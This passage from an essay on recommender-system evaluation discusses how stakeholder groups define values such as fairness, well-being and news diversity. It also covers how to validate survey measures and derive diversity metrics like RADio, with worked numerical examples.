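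Interviews are better at bringing out what people mean. *Practitioners Versus Users* (Chen, Piao and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 20 users and 10 practitioners of a Chinese platform for ordering food and other local services. The practitioners were six algorithm engineers, two product managers and two software architects. The interviews, held in April and May 2021, lasted 30 to 75 minutes, so people could explain themselves at length, but users and practitioners never had to answer each other. Interviews can also miss values that people don't bring up. The researchers dropped autonomy and control from their final set of values because interviewees paid little attention to them. That may be reasonable for ordering lunch, where several users said that little was at stake, but it would be a mistake to conclude that users of recommenders in general don't care about autonomy.

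In a workshop, participants react to each other. HERMES held three-hour sessions for the company's representatives, for outside stakeholders and for technical collaborators, mostly at the company's premises. Each session opened with a short introduction to AI ethics and human values, since some participants knew little about either. This gave everyone a common vocabulary, but people might then repeat the terms they had just learned. Atzenhofer-Baumgartner, Vogeler and Kowald (2025), in *A Multistakeholder Approach to Value-Driven Co-Design of Recommender System Evaluation Metrics*, used provocative statements instead. They ran hour-long discussions about Monasterium.net, an online archive of more than 685,000 medieval charters, with five groups of five experts. One statement was that nobody needs to know why the system recommended something as long as it is relevant. An archivist answered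 that trust and transparency were key, and that he or she always wanted to understand the reason.

Both projects kept the groups separate. Outsiders can speak more freely that way, but the researchers then have to work out where the groups disagree, instead of the participants doing so themselves.

Co-design goes further by giving participants a part in the decisions. It is closely related to participatory design, which grew out of Scandinavian projects that helped trade unions influence the technology their members worked with. Ekstrand and colleagues describe four levels of participation. In consultation, the lowest level, designers informally ask for opinions. In involvement, people contribute to some decisions. In participation, they guide the process and may set the agenda. In co-production, the highest level, they have an equal say over a project's goals and results. Ekstrand and colleagues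 repeat a common criticism of AI projects that get no further than involvement because they hold a single workshop to get comments on something the designers have already made. They want stakeholders to help decide what data a recommender uses, what it optimises and whether it is good enough to launch.

Ekstrand and colleagues admit that much of the method for finding out what each group means doesn't exist yet. Evaluation metrics are hard to interpret even for experienced designers, and no participant can observe some properties alone. Teenagers on a panel could say whether they would regret spending an evening on a feed, but none of them could tell from her own feed whether new creators were getting fair reach, because that depends on everybody's feeds. Ekstrand and colleagues suggest starting with small systems that have a well-defined use. They are also wary of letting generative AI stand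 in for participants, since the point of asking people is to represent and understand them.

For a company starting from nothing, it seems sensible to use ratings to narrow the options and conversations to find out what people meant by their ratings. Co-design is worth its extra cost mainly when the company is willing to let participants change something.

### When a shared word hides a disagreement

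Everyone Chen and colleagues interviewed was in favour of fairness. The practitioners mostly meant that similar items should get similar exposure and that users should get information of equal quality. Some engineers tracked how often the system showed little-known items. Users worried about paying more than other customers for the same meal, and many believed that the platform raised prices for regular customers. Users also cared about fairness between shops, but their objection was to shops paying for a higher place in the list.

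To help small shops, the engineers had the platform recommend them more often, but this could make users feel less fairly treated. One user said that whenever a new shop appeared, it looked as if the owner had paid a lot for the placement. A survey that asked engineers and users to rate fairness would have found agreement and missed this conflict.

Diversity had a similar problem. One engineer said the system guaranteed at least three categories among the top ten items. But many users wanted items they didn't already know, and some found the mixed lists messy and full of categories they would never order from.

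Figueroa and colleagues explain such cases by distinguishing a concept from its conceptions. People can share the concept of mental well-being but have different conceptions of what it consists of. A review they draw on lists 24 conceptions. In their own interviews and focus group, they found 13 themes, six of which matched the review. Young participants talked more about control, authenticity and connection, whereas experts talked more about reflection, and only the experts raised long-term design. The contrast is plausible but rests on only six expert interviews and one focus group of six users. The focus group also spent much of its time on one app, Dime, whose co-founder was one of the experts.

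Members of the same group also disagree. All the groups in the archive study wanted relevant recommendations, but one researcher wanted only the specific charters they were looking for, and another said that researchers need constant challenge in case they are on the wrong track. Most participants rejected popularity as a reason to recommend a charter, though one member of the system group thought it might help newcomers. The single row for teenagers in the video app's table is a similar simplification, since some teenagers may regret nothing and wish only that the app had more comedy.

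### People nobody asked

Fairness between shops was one of the main topics in the Chinese study, but Chen and colleagues interviewed no shopkeepers. They chose users and practitioners because every industrial recommender has both, which is a reasonable way to get findings that apply elsewhere. The study therefore records what users and practitioners think is fair to shopkeepers. Shopkeepers themselves might have cared more about how much their orders earn, or about having a number to call when orders suddenly stop.

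Participants in a study sometimes don't represent the group they are meant to speak for. Figueroa and colleagues describe their focus group as one of adolescent users, but its six members were aged 18 to 25, with an average age of 24, and four were university students. The researchers acknowledge that younger teenagers may see things differently and that less educated young people were missing. This is a serious gap for an app with thirteen-year-old users, because these participants could decide for themselves when to go to bed. Their wish for more control is weak evidence of what a younger child, or the child's parents, would accept.

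Recruiting harder would help, but a group can attend every workshop and still have no influence over what happens afterwards. Burke and colleagues recommend borrowing from theories of deliberative democracy and stakeholder governance, which take unequal power into account. Doing so matters most when someone has to choose between the groups' stated wishes, for instance by a vote.

### What developers can compute

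Developers always take part, and they have their own bias. KInIT's *Project HERMES* reports that business representatives emphasised the organisation's goals and efficiency, while outside stakeholders talked about users' well-being, effects on society and ethical safeguards. Developers preferred values they could turn into technical features, such as transparency, accuracy and explainability. Chen and colleagues found a similar bias. Engineers had several metrics for accuracy but none they trusted for novelty, so direct work on novelty was postponed, even though users badly wanted it. As in the research on news recommenders, a value can be left out because nobody has a metric for it, even if nobody decided it was unimportant.

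HERMES ended with a checklist of 23 solutions, which Kompan says all the stakeholders validated in the workshops. Some are easy to check, such as an incognito mode, a button for seeing less of something, or a way to turn off personalisation permanently. Others restate the problem, such as the item that the system should provide "desired values of novelty and serendipity", without specifying who desires them or how much is enough. No item mentions well-being, although KInIT names it among the outside stakeholders' main concerns. Some items may still serve it, such as the ban on profiling people by sensitive information.

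Kompan applied the checklist to two sites. Booking.com met six items and failed eight, and Martinus.sk, a Slovak bookseller, met five and failed eleven. The rest were marked "N/A", and the document notes that assessing some characteristics requires inside knowledge of the platform. The items marked "N/A" on both sites included whether the recommender profiles people by sensitive information, whether it shows paid content against users' interests, and whether the company checks for groups that it puts at a disadvantage. An outsider can see whether a button exists, but only the company can answer these more important questions.

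The evidence from HERMES is still limited. *Towards Trustworthy Multi-stakeholder Recommender Systems* (Marcinčinová, Gavornik and colleagues, 2025), a six-page workshop paper, sets out the general problem. The team has submitted the full study to the journal *Expert Systems With Applications*, but it doesn't seem to have been published yet. The checklist document doesn't name the company or give the number of participants, so nobody outside the project can tell how many people "external stakeholders" refers to.

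### The BBC's editors as the test

The BBC has advantages that most operators lack. Its Royal Charter gives it a mission, to "inform, educate and entertain" in the public interest, and five public purposes, including supporting learning and serving all the UK's communities. It also makes or commissions everything it recommends, so its editors have already checked each item. But automatic selection can still make some subjects hard to find or show a child a distressing story. When its recommendations team described its work in 2023, the BBC had no agreed metric for the values in its charter and long editorial guidelines.

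At the BBC, data scientists, product managers and editors all worked from the same charter but looked for different things in a recommender. Data scientists began with standard measures of accuracy and with coverage, the share of the catalogue that the system ever recommends. Product managers looked at whether people would choose to use the product, which they measured by default with click-through rates. Editors watched for legal risks, partiality, offence and a narrow selection. Product teams wanted personalisation to give each person more of what they liked, while editors wanted a broad and partly shared offer for the whole country. The BBC has to serve everyone in the UK, so it couldn't resolve this disagreement by concentrating on the people who are easiest to please, and the product managers said they had no good solution.

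The team made editors' acceptance the test that a new recommender had to pass:

1. All three professions met at the start, and editors and data scientists kept logs of editorial concerns, the rules that followed from them and how the code applied them.
2. They chose a model together, after editors and product managers had considered trade-offs such as higher accuracy for lower coverage.
3. Editors put together a list of difficult content, including political, legal and distressing stories, to put the system under stress.
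4. A prototype produced recommendations from sample content. Editors scored individual items on a specially designed scale in an internal web tool and added comments.
5. Data scientists adjusted the model or added rules, for example to block a type of content in some contexts, and the editors scored the results again until they reached a threshold.
6. The recommender then had to stay above a quality threshold for several weeks in a row before audiences saw it.

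This process lets an organisation act on values it can't yet define. An experienced editor doesn't need a formula to see that two stories should not appear side by side, and the logs turn some of these judgements into rules that a programmer can apply. It also exposed trade-offs before launch, when they were still easy to change. However, the team hadn't measured whether the process improved the recommendations, and it reported that people from different professions found it hard to understand each other's terms.

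Editorial acceptance is also a proxy. It measures what a group of editors will approve, which may differ from what the public values, and audiences had no direct part in the process as the team described it. Scoring items one at a time is also more useful for catching an unsuitable story than for judging how a month of recommendations affects someone's understanding of the world. And editors can't weigh in each time a model ranks a page. Once a recommender was live, the BBC still judged its success by click-through rate, which the team itself called naive.

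## Choosing a measure of well-being

The BBC used click-through rates because its team needed a number for a live service and had no better one. The operator of the video app also needs a number. If it accepts the teenagers' definition of well-being on the app, which is enjoyable time that they don't regret, the meaning can still shift at every step as its researchers decide what counts as regret, write a question or pick a behaviour that would reveal it, choose whom to ask and when, and turn the answers into a score.

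Facebook started with well-being as its goal but ended up measuring interactions. In December 2017, two of its researchers wrote that interacting with people one cares about can be good for well-being, while passively viewing content may make people feel worse. The next month, Zuckerberg told product teams to aim for "meaningful social interactions", which the company measured by asking a panel of thousands of users what they had found meaningful. In *Aligning AI Optimization to Community Well-Being*, Stray (2020) reconstructed the episode from public documents and pointed out that the link between these interactions and well-being was inferred from earlier research, and that Facebook published no evaluation of the results.

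### How to judge a measure

Construct validity is how well a measure captures the concept it is named after. No single test establishes it, so researchers collect several kinds of evidence. Suppose the app asks teenagers each morning, "Do you wish you had spent your time on the app differently last night?"

Content validity is the degree to which a measure covers every part of the concept it is meant to measure. The regret question covers only half of the teenagers' definition, since an evening can be dull without being regrettable. The app would need a second question about enjoyment.

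Convergent validity means that a measure agrees with other measures of the same thing. For example, teenagers who report regret should also tend to say that they stayed longer than they had planned. Discriminant validity means that a measure doesn't agree too closely with measures of other things. If the answers merely tracked how tired people were, the app would be measuring tiredness instead of regret. *When Does a Recommendation Spark Curiosity?* (2026) shows how to check this for a number that software computes. The study used a formula to predict how curious a film recommendation should make someone, and asked adults how curious they felt. The formula predicted their answers even after the study controlled for how novel and how unexpected each film was, so it wasn't just measuring novelty.

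Researchers who ask several questions about one concept can put numbers on both kinds of validity. Each question has a loading λ, its correlation with the common factor behind the whole set. The average variance extracted (AVE) is the mean of the squared loadings:

AVE = (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λₖ²) / k

where k is the number of questions. *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* (2026) applies the usual thresholds: loadings above 0.60, an AVE above 0.50, and a square root of the AVE that exceeds the concept's correlation with every other concept in the study. Three regret questions with loadings of 0.8, 0.75 and 0.7 have an AVE of 0.56, whose square root is 0.75. If regret then correlated at 0.8 with a general dislike of the app, it would fail, because the regret questions would have more in common with dislike than with one another. None of this works for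 a single question, and the study reports one of its own concepts without these statistics for that reason. Platforms mostly ask single questions.

A measure has predictive validity if it forecasts something that should follow from the concept it is meant to measure. For example, teenagers who report regret might be more likely to set themselves a time limit, or to be less satisfied with their lives a few months later. The choice of outcome is crucial because a question can predict ad revenue very well without measuring well-being.

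A measure is reliable if the same person gives much the same answer when nothing relevant has changed. A reliable measure can still be invalid. Watch time, for example, contains almost no measurement error but is a poor guide to regret. Numbers computed from recommendations can also be less reliable than they look. *Aligning Recommendations with User Popularity Preferences* (2026) notes that users' histories and recommendation lists are often short, so a few items can change the result.

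A measure that fails these tests may not be at fault. *The Serendiptionnaire* (2026), which presents a questionnaire about serendipity in recommendations, notes that a metric may disappoint because it is invalid or because the concept behind it is too loosely specified. It recommends testing each metric against one kind of serendipity, such as finding something useful that was hard to find. Well-being is at least as loose a concept, so its measures are better tested against something specific, such as regret about last night.

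### Whether a question means the same to everyone

The app's users include thirteen-year-olds and pensioners. The OECD's *Why and how to measure children's subjective well-being* (2026) concludes that a single question about life satisfaction works from about age 15. For children of 10 to 12, a short set of questions is more dependable. Younger children can report how they feel at the moment better than they can judge their lives. A set of questions also lets researchers test whether people of different ages or backgrounds who are equally satisfied give equal answers, which a single question doesn't allow. Parents' answers can't replace children's, because children's priorities often differ from what adults assume. According to the OECD, the nine areas that matter most to children include their life online and having a say.

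Translation causes similar problems. One standard survey question is how worthwhile people feel the things they do in life are. The OECD reports that in some languages, people took this to be about their achievements or whether their actions were futile. Cultures also differ in how readily people report extreme emotions. The OECD therefore suggests subtracting a person's average score for negative feelings from their average for positive ones, which removes some of this difference.

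In 2019, the economists Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang raised the more basic objection that nobody knows whether the step from 6 to 7 on a satisfaction scale is as big as the step from 2 to 3. Different assumptions about the steps can reverse which of two groups appears happier on average. The usual reply is that people's answers predict what they do. For example, people dissatisfied with their jobs are more likely to quit, and people dissatisfied with their marriages are more likely to divorce. That is good evidence that the scales measure something real, but it doesn't show that the steps are equal. An operator who assigns users at random to two versions of a feed can at least expect both groups to have the same mix of people who rate generously and people who rate sparingly.

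### What platforms already count

Cunningham and colleagues sort the numbers that platforms collect into six kinds.

| Kind of metric | Example on the video app | What it can show about well-being | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retention | Days per month on which a person opens the app | That people choose to come back | Whether they are glad they did |
| Engagement | Watch time, likes | What held their attention | Whether it was worth their attention |
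| Quality metric | A clickbait score, the same for every viewer | That a video has a known fault or merit | What it does to a particular viewer |
| Item-level survey | "Was this video worth your time?" | A viewer's own verdict on one video | The evening as a whole |
| User-level survey | A question about life satisfaction or last night's session | How the person or the session is going | Which video, if any, made the difference |
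| User control | Blocking a topic | What some people firmly don't want | Everyone who never touches the settings |

Surveys can give a more representative picture of users than engagement or controls can. A small share of users accounts for most clicks and most use of the settings, whereas a platform can survey a random sample. But surveys yield few answers. Five of the seven platforms at Cunningham and colleagues' workshop used item-level surveys and trained models to predict how everyone else would have answered. One platform reported that the typical correlation between these predictions and real answers was only about 0.2.

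The wording of a survey question strongly affects the answers. Workshop participants had often found that asking "Does this post make you angry?" gets different answers from asking whether the post would make *people* angry. They also found it hard to get ratings other than 4 or 5 on a five-point scale. "Worth your time" is an easy standard to meet, and it doesn't separate videos that were somewhat worth watching from those that were very much worth watching. YouTube addressed this by offering one negative answer, "not good", and four positive ones, up to "absolutely outstanding".

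Some platforms also abuse this sensitivity by trying out wordings until they find a question whose answers correlate with a quality metric they already have. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers matched its other measures of misinformation. Agreement with an existing measure is normally evidence of convergent validity, but it is much weaker evidence when the platform chose the question to produce that agreement.

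User-level surveys can pick up experiences that classifiers miss. A message from a former friend may be harassment even though a stranger would see nothing wrong with it. Meta has asked users which bad experiences, including bullying, they had in the past seven days. Answers to narrow questions like this one respond to changes in ranking more often than answers to questions about life in general, which seldom change detectably in an experiment. Cunningham and colleagues suggest session-level surveys as a compromise, in which the platform asks about a user's last visit at the start of the next one. The teenagers' regret question is an example.

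### Five candidates

The table compares the main candidates. The wording is that of the original instruments, except for the regret question, which is invented.

| Measure | Wording | Closest theory of well-being | How often one can ask | Traceable to one video? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life satisfaction | "Overall, how satisfied are you with life as a whole these days?" (0 to 10) | Desire theories that look at a whole life | About once a year in national surveys | No |
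| Momentary mood | "Was this moment pleasant or unpleasant?" (−3 to +3) | Hedonism | Several times a day, for a few volunteers | To an activity, seldom to a video |
| Mental-health screen (PHQ-4) | "Feeling down, depressed or hopeless" and three other problems | None directly, though health is on many objective lists | Every two weeks at most | No |
| Worth and regret | "Was this video worth your time?" or "Do you wish you had spent your time differently?" | Desire theories that count considered desires | After any video or session, for a small sample | Yes for worth, to a session for regret |
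| IEEE 7010 | Indicators from twelve areas of life | Objective lists, with some subjective parts | Before launch, then at intervals | No |

Life satisfaction has the longest record of the five, and the OECD recommends it for surveys with room for only one question. Respondents give a considered judgement, so one wasted evening shouldn't change their answer much. That makes the measure suitable for checking after a year whether an app has affected people's lives, but not for comparing two comedy clips. A purely hedonistic evaluation would need a different measure, because people can be satisfied with a hard life. The question about whether things are worthwhile comes closer to measuring eudaimonia, the sense of functioning well, and its answers differ enough from those on life satisfaction to justify asking both questions.

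Mood reports come closest to what Bentham had in mind. In a time-use diary, people write down what they did, where and with whom, and how pleasant each activity was. The OECD considers such diaries the gold standard for measuring emotions in population surveys. A cheaper method asks people how happy, worried, calm and sad they felt yesterday, each from 0 to 10. If the seventeen-year-old answers 8 for happy, 5 for calm, 4 for worried and 2 for sad, her balance is the average of 8 and 5 minus the average of 4 and 2, or 3.5. Any one person's yesterday may have been unusual, so the OECD advises against these questions in surveys of fewer than 2,000 people and would prefer at least 5,000. A large platform can easily survey that many. But a platform guided by mood reports would favour the comedy hour over the guitar lesson, since practising chords is often unpleasant.

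Mental-health screens are for finding people at risk. On the PHQ-4, people rate how often four problems have bothered them in the past two weeks, from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("nearly every day"), and the ratings are added up. A total of 3 to 5 indicates mild distress and 9 to 12 severe distress. Someone who felt nervous, worried, low and uninterested on several days each would score 4. These screens could reveal serious harm, which any operator should want to know about. But they provide little information about the majority who score near zero, and a feed could waste a healthy teenager's evenings for years without raising her score. An operator that collects the answers also holds very sensitive data on its users. The WHO-5, a companion scale, has five positive statements, such as "I woke up feeling fresh and rested", and yields a score from 0 to 100.

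Questions about worth and regret are the only candidates that connect well-being to particular content or sessions. They suit desire theories because they prompt people to reflect on what they just did. How much people reflect depends on when they are asked. Mood is best measured immediately, since people soon forget how they felt, but regret may not appear until the next morning. These questions also let users judge by their own standards, which an objective list theorist would not accept.

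IEEE 7010 takes the broadest view. Schiff, Ayesh and colleagues (2020), in *IEEE 7010*, who helped write the standard, quote its definition of well-being as "continuous and sustainable physical, mental, and social flourishing", in which people's economic needs are met and the natural environment thrives. Its twelve areas are affect, community, culture, education, economy, environment, human settlements, health, government, psychological well-being, satisfaction with life, and work. An organisation that follows the standard works through five activities:

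1. It analyses its product and asks users and other stakeholders about possible effects.
2. It picks indicators for those effects, mostly from established surveys and statistics, and puts them on a dashboard. For each one it records the source and the reason for the choice.
3. It collects data from users and from similar people who don't use the product, before they start and then over time.
4. It analyses the data and improves the product.
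5. It repeats the process and revises the dashboard.

The standard is a "recommended practice", meaning it sets out what organisations should do without requiring it. IEEE (2020) published it on 1 May 2020, still lists it as active and offers it free. Its strength is that a company following it has to look beyond its own users and justify every indicator it picks. Its weakness, Stray argues, is that many of the indicators were designed for public policy. One of its sources, the OECD's Better Life Index, includes rooms per person and the homicide rate, which a video recommender is unlikely to change. There were no case studies of the standard's use when it came out. IEEE's *P7010.1*, a follow-on project about corporate reporting, doesn't set metrics either.

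None of the five measures both describes how someone's life is going and can be tied to a particular video. The reasonable response is to use a fast measure and a slow one, and check whether the fast one predicts the slow one. *Position* (2026), which argues for optimising chatbots for well-being, proposes a similar approach. Developers would follow up with volunteers days or weeks later, use the answers for evaluation first, and train on them only after validating them. On the video app, the operator could ask a sample of teenagers about single videos in March and about their lives in June. If those who gave higher scores in March did not report better lives in June, the operator should suspect that the question about videos measures something other than well-being, although the effect might also be too small to detect.

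June is a guess, however, because there is little evidence on timing. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* (2025) found almost no published work on how long a change to a recommender takes to affect people's experience, or how long the effect lasts. The paper comes from the team behind POPROX, a news platform for research. POPROX also has to limit how many questions it asks, because its readers are unpaid volunteers. It keeps surveys short by taking one question from each validated scale and rotating the topics from week to week, but the reliability of a full scale doesn't carry over to a single question from it.

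### Retentive Relevance

*Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports an unusually thorough test by Meta of an item-level question. The researchers asked users immediately after a video how likely they were to return to the platform "to view more posts like this", with five possible answers from "Very likely" to "Very unlikely". In separate surveys, they asked whether the video was worth the user's time and how well it matched the user's interests. The surveys ran in 18 countries between December 2024 and January 2025 and collected 63,708 answers about returning, 76,263 about time and 58,872 about interests. They appeared at random, even after videos that people had skipped, and the researchers weighted the answers to correct for differences between people who respond to surveys and people who don't.

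Before launch, eight Americans thought aloud while answering the questions, and seven could consistently tell the new question from the other two. Eight is a normal number of participants for finding confusing wording, but it is little evidence about how people in 17 other countries understood the question, even though the team checked its translations by translating them back into the original language.

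To test convergent validity, the researchers averaged each user's answers within each type of content and correlated the averages. Intention to return correlated at 0.63 with "worth your time" and at 0.58 with matching interests, both well below 0.85, a common threshold for considering two questions redundant. For subjects such as learning and DIY, intention to return correlated more strongly with "worth your time" (0.69) than with matching interests (0.55). For subjects such as celebrities and fashion, it correlated more strongly with matching interests (0.65) than with "worth your time" (0.51). Bakhshi and colleagues take this as evidence of discriminant validity, and it does show that the question doesn't duplicate either of the others. But it could also mean that the question measures different things for different videos, which would be a drawback.

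The researchers then tested whether the answers improved a model's predictions of who would come back the next day. The model already included each user's activity from the past 28 days and from that day. The table shows its accuracy and, in brackets, its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random user who returned above a random user who didn't (0.5 is no better than chance).

| Model | All users | Users with little history |
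|---|---|---|
| No survey answer | 78.0% (0.830) | 73.0% (0.630) |
| With intention to return | 83.0% (0.860) | 76.0% (0.700) |
| With "worth your time" | 78.0% (0.828) | 73.2% (0.632) |
| With matching interests | 78.2% (0.838) | 73.1% (0.635) |

Only the question about returning made a significant difference. When Meta used predicted answers to adjust its ranking for 14 days, sessions per user rose by 0.03%, reported content fell by 1.4% and "not interested" feedback fell by 2.6%.

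These are good results for a measure of whether people will return. The paper reports no test of whether the same person gives the same answer twice, and it didn't compare the answers with any measure of well-being. It lists optimising for retention at the expense of well-being as a risk, and acknowledges that one day and two weeks are too short to establish lasting value to users.

A user's intention to return is some evidence of value. A user who has just watched an irritating clip to the end can say that she doesn't expect to come back for more, whereas her watch time wouldn't show her irritation. The drop in complaints suggests that the question helped identify some content people disliked. But users answer it by predicting their own behaviour, and they can correctly predict that they will continue a bad habit. Someone addicted to Parfit's pleasureless drug would truthfully answer "Very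 likely". The seventeen-year-old might give the same answer after her hour of comedy, even if she wished she had practised the guitar.

Intending to return is therefore not well-being under any of the main theories, although the two often go together. The "worth your time" question is closer to well-being than the question about intending to return, because users answer it by judging value, but it did not improve the prediction of retention. A company that keeps whichever survey question best predicts retention would drop it.

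### One indicator for each party

The video app's other stakeholders need measures too. Suppose the operator picks one indicator for each group's definition of well-being and then tests a change. After 10 p.m. on school nights, users under 18 would see only new videos from accounts they follow, so their feed would eventually run out. The figures are invented.

| Party | Indicator | Before | After |
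|---|---|---|---|
| Teenagers | Next-day answers that express no regret | 61% | 66% |
| Parents | School nights on which a teenager's account is idle after 11 p.m. | 70% | 82% |
| Creators | New videos that reach 500 viewers within a week | 40% | 33% |
| Operator | Weekly visits per user that don't follow a notification | 9.0 | 8.7 |

Teenagers and parents gain, and the operator loses a little. Creators lose because bored teenagers late at night had been the audience most willing to try someone new. More measurement will not settle whether this is an improvement, because the groups want different things and each indicator may already be accurate.

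Two of the measured gains are also doubtful. Parents wanted their children to sleep, but an idle account shows only that a teenager has left this app, possibly for another one. The operator could ask a sample of teenagers how long they slept, which has better content validity but costs more and depends on honest answers. The fall in regret might come from a change in who answers the survey. If the teenagers who used to stay until one in the morning now leave early and no longer get the survey, measured regret falls even if nobody feels any different. The operator should ask the same random sample of account holders about regret before and after the change, including those who didn't open the app.

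### The same video for another person, or at another hour

An average can hide harm even when everyone answers honestly. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of diet videos, which may be fine for most people but dangerous for someone with an eating disorder. Suppose 100 people watch one, and 95 gain one point on some measure of well-being while five lose ten. The average effect is (95 − 50)/100 = +0.45, so a recommender that relies on the average would show the video more often. Reporting results for separate groups helps if the operator knows who belongs to which group. The operator usually doesn't know who has an eating disorder, but it can still look at the people with the most exposure. Cunningham and colleagues cite a change to YouTube's recommender that aimed to reduce the "unhealthy" content seen by the 5% of users who saw the most of it.

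Even close study of one person may not show how recommended content affected them. Van der Maden and colleagues describe a teenager whose eating habits change. The cause may be an Instagram feed full of one body type, or a breakup or new fitness programme that the platform has no data on. Standard scales also don't account for differences between products, such as physical health being central to a diet app and social connection to a social network. A scale made for one app can be more sensitive, but the app's operator has to validate it from scratch.

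Time of day also matters. A guitar tutorial at five in the afternoon is what the seventeen-year-old has been missing, but if she watches it at half past midnight before an exam, she loses an hour of sleep. The video's quality score is the same both times, and if a survey appeared right afterwards, she might well say both times that the video was worth her time. Her answers would be more likely to differ if the survey came the next day.

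## Several measures for one value: diversity in news

Most measures of well-being come from psychology and public statistics, and they match the philosophers' theories only loosely. Researchers on news instead started from competing accounts of what diversity is for and turned each into a formula. Diversity was the most popular value in the review of news recommenders, so there is plenty of work to compare.

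### What diverse news is for

Helberger (2019) argues in *On the Democratic Role of News Recommenders* that judging whether a recommender is diverse enough requires deciding what role the media should play in a democracy. The media inform citizens and provide a forum for different ideas. Theories of democracy disagree about how much each role matters and what a good citizen has to do.

On a liberal view, citizens decide for themselves what to read, and their main political act is voting. A recommender should follow their interests, give them control over its settings and respect their privacy. Citizens need to hear about crises and elections, but this news can appear elsewhere on the site. If someone freely chooses cat videos and celebrity gossip, that's fine. Even a filter bubble, in which people see only what already interests them, may help experts deepen their expertise.

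On a participatory view, citizens help run their community and so shouldn't ignore politics. The recommender should show them all the significant interests in society, roughly in proportion to their size, and it may nudge a reader of celebrity news towards politics. On a deliberative view, people also form their opinions by arguing with each other. The recommender should then give viewpoints equal space, whatever their popularity, and present them in a calm tone. Personalisation is useful here because a system with data on someone's beliefs can find articles that challenge them.

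According to critical theories, which Helberger covers only briefly, polite debate can hide inequality. A critical recommender would promote marginalised voices and allow an angry or provocative tone. She doubts that such a recommender would develop under normal market conditions, though a campaign group or public broadcaster might want one.

Helberger concludes that there is "no gold standard". One objection is that four models are too few. *Algorithmic News Diversity and Democratic Theory* argues that research on news diversity relies mostly on liberal and deliberative theories, which ask how to resolve disagreements rationally, and neglects agonism, a tradition that treats conflict as a lasting part of politics. A newsroom that accepted this criticism would need a fifth set of targets, which it could derive in the same way.

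### The usual measure

Computer scientists usually measure diversity as the average dissimilarity between the items in a list, called intra-list distance:

ILD = 2/(n(n − 1)) × Σ d(i, j)

Here n is the number of items, d(i, j) is the distance between items i and j, and the sum runs over every pair. For news, d usually depends on how many words two articles share. *Building normative diversity into algorithmic news recommendations* (Vrijenhoek, 2026) traces this near-standard formula to a 2011 paper and explains that it is appealing because it works equally well for films, songs and job candidates.

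The formula works in any field because it leaves out what matters in each one. It doesn't specify which differences count or how much difference is enough, and it doesn't account for anything outside the list, including what the reader saw yesterday. A list with a football report, a recipe, a horoscope and a story about a celebrity wedding would score very high. Four articles arguing for different positions on one bill would score lower because they share a vocabulary, although a deliberative democrat would much prefer them.

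### Five metrics from four theories

Vrijenhoek, Möller and colleagues (2020), in *Recommenders with a mission*, a team that included Helberger, derived five metrics from the four models:

- Calibration compares the topics or the difficulty of the recommended articles with those in the reader's history.
- Fragmentation compares the news events that different readers see.
- Activation concerns how emotional the articles are, on the theory that emotion moves people to act.
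- Representation concerns which opinions appear, and in what proportions.
- Alternative Voices concerns who is speaking or mentioned, and in particular whether they belong to a minority.

The table shows what each model requires. "Low" means the recommendations should be close to whatever the metric compares them with, and a dash means the model has no requirement.

| Metric | Liberal | Participatory | Deliberative | Critical |
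|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration (topic) | Low | High | – | – |
| Calibration (difficulty) | Low | Low | – | – |
| Fragmentation | High | Low | Low | – |
| Activation | – | Medium | Low | High |
| Representation | – | In proportion | Equal | Inverse |
| Alternative Voices | – | Medium | – | High |

The original formulas had different scales, with Calibration running from zero to infinity and Activation from −1 to 1. Only Fragmentation depended on the order of the articles. *RADio* (Vrijenhoek, Bénédict and colleagues, 2022) replaced all five with a single formula that compares two distributions. One describes the recommended list, for example by the share of each viewpoint in it. The other is a target, which may come from the available articles, the reader's history or another reader's list.

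Since people mostly look at the top of a list, each item's weight is 1 divided by its position. The weighted share of a property x in the list is then

Q(x) = (sum of the weights of items with x) / (sum of all weights)

If P is the target distribution and M is the average of P and Q, the score is

D(P, Q) = √( ½ Σ P(x) log₂(P(x)/M(x)) + ½ Σ Q(x) log₂(Q(x)/M(x)) )

This is the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap.

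### Two lists that swap places

Suppose the video app opens a news tab while the city is debating whether to close its centre to cars. Three quarters of the available videos argue for the closure and one quarter argue against it. The app picks four videos, three for and one against. List A puts the opposing video third, and list B puts it first.

The weights for the four positions are 1, ½, ⅓ and ¼, which add up to about 2.08, so the positions carry 48%, 24%, 16% and 12% of the total. In list A, the case against the closure therefore gets a share of 0.16 and the case for it gets 0.84. A participatory recommender should match the proportions in the pool, 0.25 and 0.75. The averages of the two distributions are 0.205 and 0.795, which gives

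Σ P log₂(P/M) = 0.25 × log₂(0.25/0.205) + 0.75 × log₂(0.75/0.795) ≈ 0.0085

Σ Q log₂(Q/M) = 0.16 × log₂(0.16/0.205) + 0.84 × log₂(0.84/0.795) ≈ 0.0095

Half of their sum is 0.0090, and the square root of that is about 0.09. The same steps give the other scores. A lower score is better in every row, because each row contains the model's target.

| Model | Target share for opponents | List A | List B |
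|---|---|---|---|
| Participatory | 25% | **0.09** | 0.20 |
| Deliberative | 50% | 0.31 | **0.02** |
| Critical | 75% | 0.52 | **0.24** |

List A is better for a participatory newsroom and list B for a deliberative or critical one. Intra-list distance is the same for both, because they contain the same four videos and therefore the same pairs. A liberal newsroom would check whether the viewer cares about traffic policy instead of using this table.

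The critical target inverts the proportions, so it promotes whichever opinion is rare in the pool, even if the people who hold it are powerful. If the opponents of the closure are mostly car dealers, list B does little for the marginalised. This is one reason Alternative Voices is a separate metric.

### What the formula can't see

The score shows how far a list diverges from the pool, but not in which direction. A list with no opponents of the closure scores 0.37 against the pool, compared with 0.20 for list B, so anyone who simply looked for a high divergence would prefer the list that leaves out the minority. The 2020 paper avoids this for Representation by inverting the target, then looking for a low score. But its original Activation metric had a sign that showed whether a list was more or less emotional than the pool, and the unified version lost it, so a very calm list and a very angry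 one can now get the same score.

*D-RDW* (2025) presents an algorithm for steering lists towards chosen distributions and tests it on articles from the Danish tabloid Ekstra Bladet. Political parties didn't get equal coverage in the data, so the researchers counted a large divergence from the data as good. That is reasonable only if the lists diverge towards equality, so it helps that they also report older measures of balance between parties. *Democratizing News Recommenders* (2025), which applies the metrics to the pool of candidates before ranking, warns that the scores aren't inherently "good" or "bad".

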